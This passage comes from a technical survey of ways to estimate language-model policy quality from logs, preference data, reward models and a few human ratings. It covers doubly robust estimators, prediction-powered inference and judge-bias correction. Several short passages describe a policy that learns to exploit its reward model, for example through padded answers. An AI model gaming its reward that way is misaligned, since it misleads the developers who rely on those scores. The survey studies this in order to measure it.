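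The doubly robust estimator can correct the estimate even with this reward. The correction is 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.981) + 0.7 × (0.9 − 1.253) ≈ 0.197, which brings the estimate back to 0.78. All the information about quality comes from the logged ratings, and the implicit reward is only an arbitrary starting point. With long responses, almost all the importance weights fall to near zero, so the correction disappears and the estimate is again the KL divergence.

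To avoid scoring a policy with its own implicit reward, the developer can fit an explicit reward model to the logged ratings or use the frozen implicit reward of a different policy.

### Logs of preferences

Preference data are also a kind of log, since people compared responses that some earlier policy wrote. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate from such data how often people would prefer a target policy's response to the reference policy's. If both responses in each pair came from the reference policy, w is the importance weight, and Z is 1 when the first response won and 0 otherwise, then

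preference for π = average over pairs of ½ [ w(y₁) · Z + w(y₂) · (1 − Z) ]

When the two policies are identical, every weight is 1 and the formula correctly gives one half. The doubly robust version starts from a preference model's predictions and applies the weights to the model's errors.

One test of this used a policy trained with DPO to write positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier labeling the pairs. The true probability that its reviews would be preferred to the reference's was 0.681. The test introduced two faults into the estimator, replacing the preference model with random numbers and computing the weights from a model that hadn't been fine-tuned for reviews. Over 500 simulations, the error became small with a moderately large sample if either the preference model or the weights were right. When both were wrong, the error barely fell after 800 pairs.

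They also used the estimate as a training objective, with a cap on extreme weights. In summarization, GPT-4o preferred the resulting policy to those from seven DPO variants between 57.5% and 98.5% of the time. In dialogue, the policy beat one trained by PPO with the same reward model 57% of the time. The method still uses an explicit reward model and mainly protects against that model's mistakes. To compare the finished policies, they used fresh responses and a judge instead of their own estimator, which is understandable because the theory requires the weights to stay below a fixed limit.

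### Logs of prompts and of users' choices

The weights are easier to manage if the policy being evaluated makes a smaller decision. Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, keep the language model frozen and study a policy that only chooses which of 1,000 prompts to give it. The log then needs one probability per record, that of the chosen prompt. Ordinary importance weighting is still very noisy with 1,000 options, so they compute the weights over groups of similar sentences. If two prompts lead to nearly the same movie description, a user's reaction to one is evidence about the other.

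Their main experiment used 50,000 logged records. Mistral-7B wrote personalized movie descriptions, and a smaller reward model trained on MovieLens ratings stood in for the users. The researchers learned a new prompt policy instead of only evaluating one, and measured its improvement over descriptions written without any added prompt. On average, the improvement was about five times as large as with the other methods, which included the direct method, importance weighting and a doubly robust combination. The experiment shows that the method handles the gap in the log, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't measure how much real people would like the descriptions.

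A harder problem, which statisticians call confounding, arises when users choose the model themselves. Suppose 80% of readers like short summaries and 20% like long ones, and readers rate the kind they like 0.9 and the other kind 0.5. A model that writes short summaries would average 0.82 across all readers, and one that writes long summaries would average 0.58. But if every reader picks the model that suits them, both models average 0.9 in the log. Reweighting by prompt can't fix this, because readers' tastes can't be inferred from the prompts.

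Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine the log with a small experiment that assigns models at random and a simulator that reruns each model on stored prompts. The simulator can supply the responses because a language model's output depends only on its input and on chance, and the experiment supplies ratings free of self-selection. Their theorem is that these two sources are enough. The value of model a on prompt x is

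average over responses y that model a generates for x of r*(x, y)

where r*(x, y) is the average rating of that response in the randomized experiment. This is the direct method again, with a reward learned from randomized ratings. The log isn't needed to make the comparison valid, but it can make the estimate more precise. The theorem covers only single responses, and it assumes that the experiment includes the kinds of responses that the simulator produces.

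One study tested six ways of estimating the reward, using news article summaries written by 20 candidate models. It measured regret, which is how much worse the recommended model's summary is than the best available one. With 20 randomized ratings and 2,000 log records, the estimator that ignored the log had an average regret of 0.0170, compared with 0.0128 for the best method that used it. With 200 randomized ratings, ignoring the log was slightly better, at 0.0121 compared with 0.0128.

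The doubly robust correction reduced the typical error in a model's estimated value from 0.048 to 0.039 when the reward came from the confounded log alone, but raised it from 0.084 to 0.161 when the reward came from the randomized ratings alone. When an experiment assigns 20 models at random, each model gets only about five of every 100 ratings, and the correction multiplies the error on each of those ratings by 20. The researchers constructed the logs behind all of these figures by resampling stored summaries, and they recommend confirming any deployment decision with a live randomized test.

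For agents that take many steps, the logged data may come from a mixture of systems whose action probabilities nobody recorded. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids importance weights by training a model to simulate what would happen under the new policy. The estimate then depends on the simulator's accuracy in situations the old agents rarely reached.

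### Predicting a policy before training it

Implicit rewards can help with evaluation if some outside reward tells the evaluator how to combine them. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, ask what policy reinforcement learning would produce for a new reward, given several existing policies that started from the same reference and trained on other rewards. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, with weight α_k on the k-th, the formula for the optimal policy gives

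π_new(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( sum over k of α_k log[ π_k(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] )

Suppose we combine two policies, each with a weight of one half. If one makes a response four times as likely as the reference does and the other makes it half as likely, the combined policy multiplies the response's reference probability by √4 × √0.5 ≈ 1.41 before renormalizing.

To find the weights, the researchers sample responses to a small calibration set of prompts and score them with the new reward. They subtract each prompt's average from both the scores and the log ratios, which removes the unknown constant for each prompt, and then linearly regress the scores on the log ratios. The new reward must therefore be available as an explicit function or model, but it has to score only the calibration set, not the huge number of responses in a training run.

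The predictions were compared with trained policies, mostly starting from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. For combinations of four well-regarded reward models, the predicted policy's gain in reward was typically within 5% of the trained policy's gain. When the existing policies came from DPO on fixed responses, the typical error was 19%. These DPO-based predictions often got the reward roughly right but the behavior wrong. They were closer to the trained policy than the reference was in only 13 of 32 cases.

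The prediction can work even when the new reward is not an exact combination of the old ones. Five policies trained on small reward models were enough to predict the result of training on an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the same family. The prediction matched the trained policy's gain and was closer to that policy than a second training run was. The researchers judge whether to trust a prediction by its coverage score, which is the share of the variation in the new reward that the regression explains on held-out calibration responses. They counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half of the gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the reference was. Of the 23 predictions with high coverage, 3 failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with low coverage.

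Hamidieh and colleagues warn that a policy may exploit rare, overrated responses that the calibration set doesn't contain. This makes overoptimization harder to foresee, because it often begins with such responses. PoEM also predicts only what a reward will produce, not whether people will like it.

### Many model scores and a few human labels

The doubly robust correction works badly for language models because of the weights, and a team can get rid of the weights by collecting a few human ratings of the target policy's own responses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, provide the statistics. The reward model scores a large number N of responses, people also rate a random sample of n others, and the estimate is

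V = average over the N responses of r̂ + average over the n rated responses of ( r − r̂ )

The second term is the negative of the reward model's average error. If the labeled responses come from the target policy, then π₀ = π, every importance weight equals 1, and the doubly robust formula reduces to this one. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that this formula resembles an older doubly robust estimator from research on missing data.

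Suppose a reward model gives 10,000 responses an average of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 300 other responses that people have rated, it scores 0.08 too high on average. The estimate is 0.62, and its standard error is

√( variance of the errors / n + variance of the scores / N )

If the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.35 and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error is √(0.1225/300 + 0.04/10,000) ≈ 0.020. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.45, using them alone would give a standard error of 0.45/√300 ≈ 0.026. Adding the reward model's scores to the 300 ratings therefore gives about the same precision as 490 ratings alone.

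The estimate is right on average even if the reward model is badly biased or on a different scale from the ratings. But a poor reward model makes the interval wider, possibly wider than with the ratings alone, as *PPI++* (2023) points out. To address this, *PPI++* multiplies the reward model's contribution by a factor λ chosen from the data. Setting λ = 0 ignores the scores, and setting λ = 1 gives the formula above.

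A policy's own implicit reward can also serve as r̂, provided that people rate a random sample of that policy's responses and the policy didn't train on those ratings. The human ratings remove the circularity, but a score that reflects only how far the policy has moved from its reference model probably won't make the estimate much more precise than the ratings alone would.

### When a biased reward model still compares policies correctly

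A team can compare two policies by their raw reward model scores if the model's average error is the same for both. Otherwise, it needs human ratings for each policy. Suppose a reward model scores policy A at 0.65 and policy B at 0.72, but overrates A by 0.05 and B by 0.15 because B has learned to exploit it. Correcting each score with that policy's own ratings gives 0.60 for A and 0.57 for B, so A is better. If the team has ratings only for A and subtracts 0.05 from both scores, it gets 0.60 and 0.67, and B still wrongly leads by 0.07.

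Correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make the comparison less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies judges that mark answers right or wrong. A common correction takes the share of answers the judge passed, subtracts the rate at which it passes wrong answers, and divides by J, the difference between its pass rates on right and wrong answers. Suppose the judge passes 80% of A's right answers, 90% of B's right answers and 40% of either model's wrong ones. If A is 60% accurate and B is 55% accurate, the judge passes 64% of A's answers and 67.5% of B's. Applying A's J of 0.4 to both models increases B's false lead from 3.5 points to 8.75.

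Fiedler found the same kind of failure on real data. When two judges graded two small models' biology answers, J was 0.09 and 0.18 for one model's answers but 0.38 and 0.53 for the other's. A correction that assumed a single J favored the wrong model with high confidence. In simulations, PPI++ with separate labels for each model produced 95% intervals that contained the true value close to 95% of the time, even with poor judges.

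Labels for the old policy's responses can still help evaluate a new one if the reward model makes similar errors on similar text. Xiang and colleagues represent each response as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. They then weight the old labeled responses so that the weighted set resembles the new policy's responses as closely as possible. This doesn't require either policy's probabilities. The table gives the average error in estimated win rates when several small judges supplied the scores.

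| Method | Arena votes, GPT-4 | Arena votes, GPT-3.5 Turbo | RewardBench 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.414 | 0.272 | 0.273 |
| Doubly robust | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.125 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.139 |
| PPI++ | 0.301 | 0.196 | 0.138 |
| OTROPE | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.103 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as judge, uncorrected | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.159 |

PPI++ did badly on the Arena votes, probably because its λ is chosen to reduce noise. A small λ pulls the estimate toward the average of the human labels, and here those labels are for a different model's answers. OTROPE had the smallest errors, but even a 5-point error in a win rate is too large to tell two neighboring checkpoints apart. Its central assumption is also doubtful for a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model through style, since a padded answer and a plain one can mean the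 same thing while the reward model's errors on them are very different.

The labels also have to be a random sample. Leaderboards often choose the next pair of models to compare based on earlier votes. Most prediction-powered methods don't allow for that, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), which extends them to this case. If the people who leave ratings differ from those who don't, the estimate needs a further correction. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests one such correction and finds that its intervals are more reliable when the judge's scores correlate better with human ratings. Even GPT-5's scores predicted individual ratings only roughly, with a correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.23 for GPT-4o Mini.

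A newly released model has no human ratings. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) handles this case by using a reward model's errors on earlier models to estimate how wrong it might be about the new one. Using 280,737 comparisons among 74 models on the Arena platform, it measures the gap between each model's human win rate and its win rate according to Arena's reward model, then uses the spread of those gaps to put an interval around the next model's score. This works if the new model's gap is typical of the earlier ones. A developer who had trained a model against Arena's reward model, or a similar one, would have no reason to expect a typical gap and would need people to rate that model's answers.
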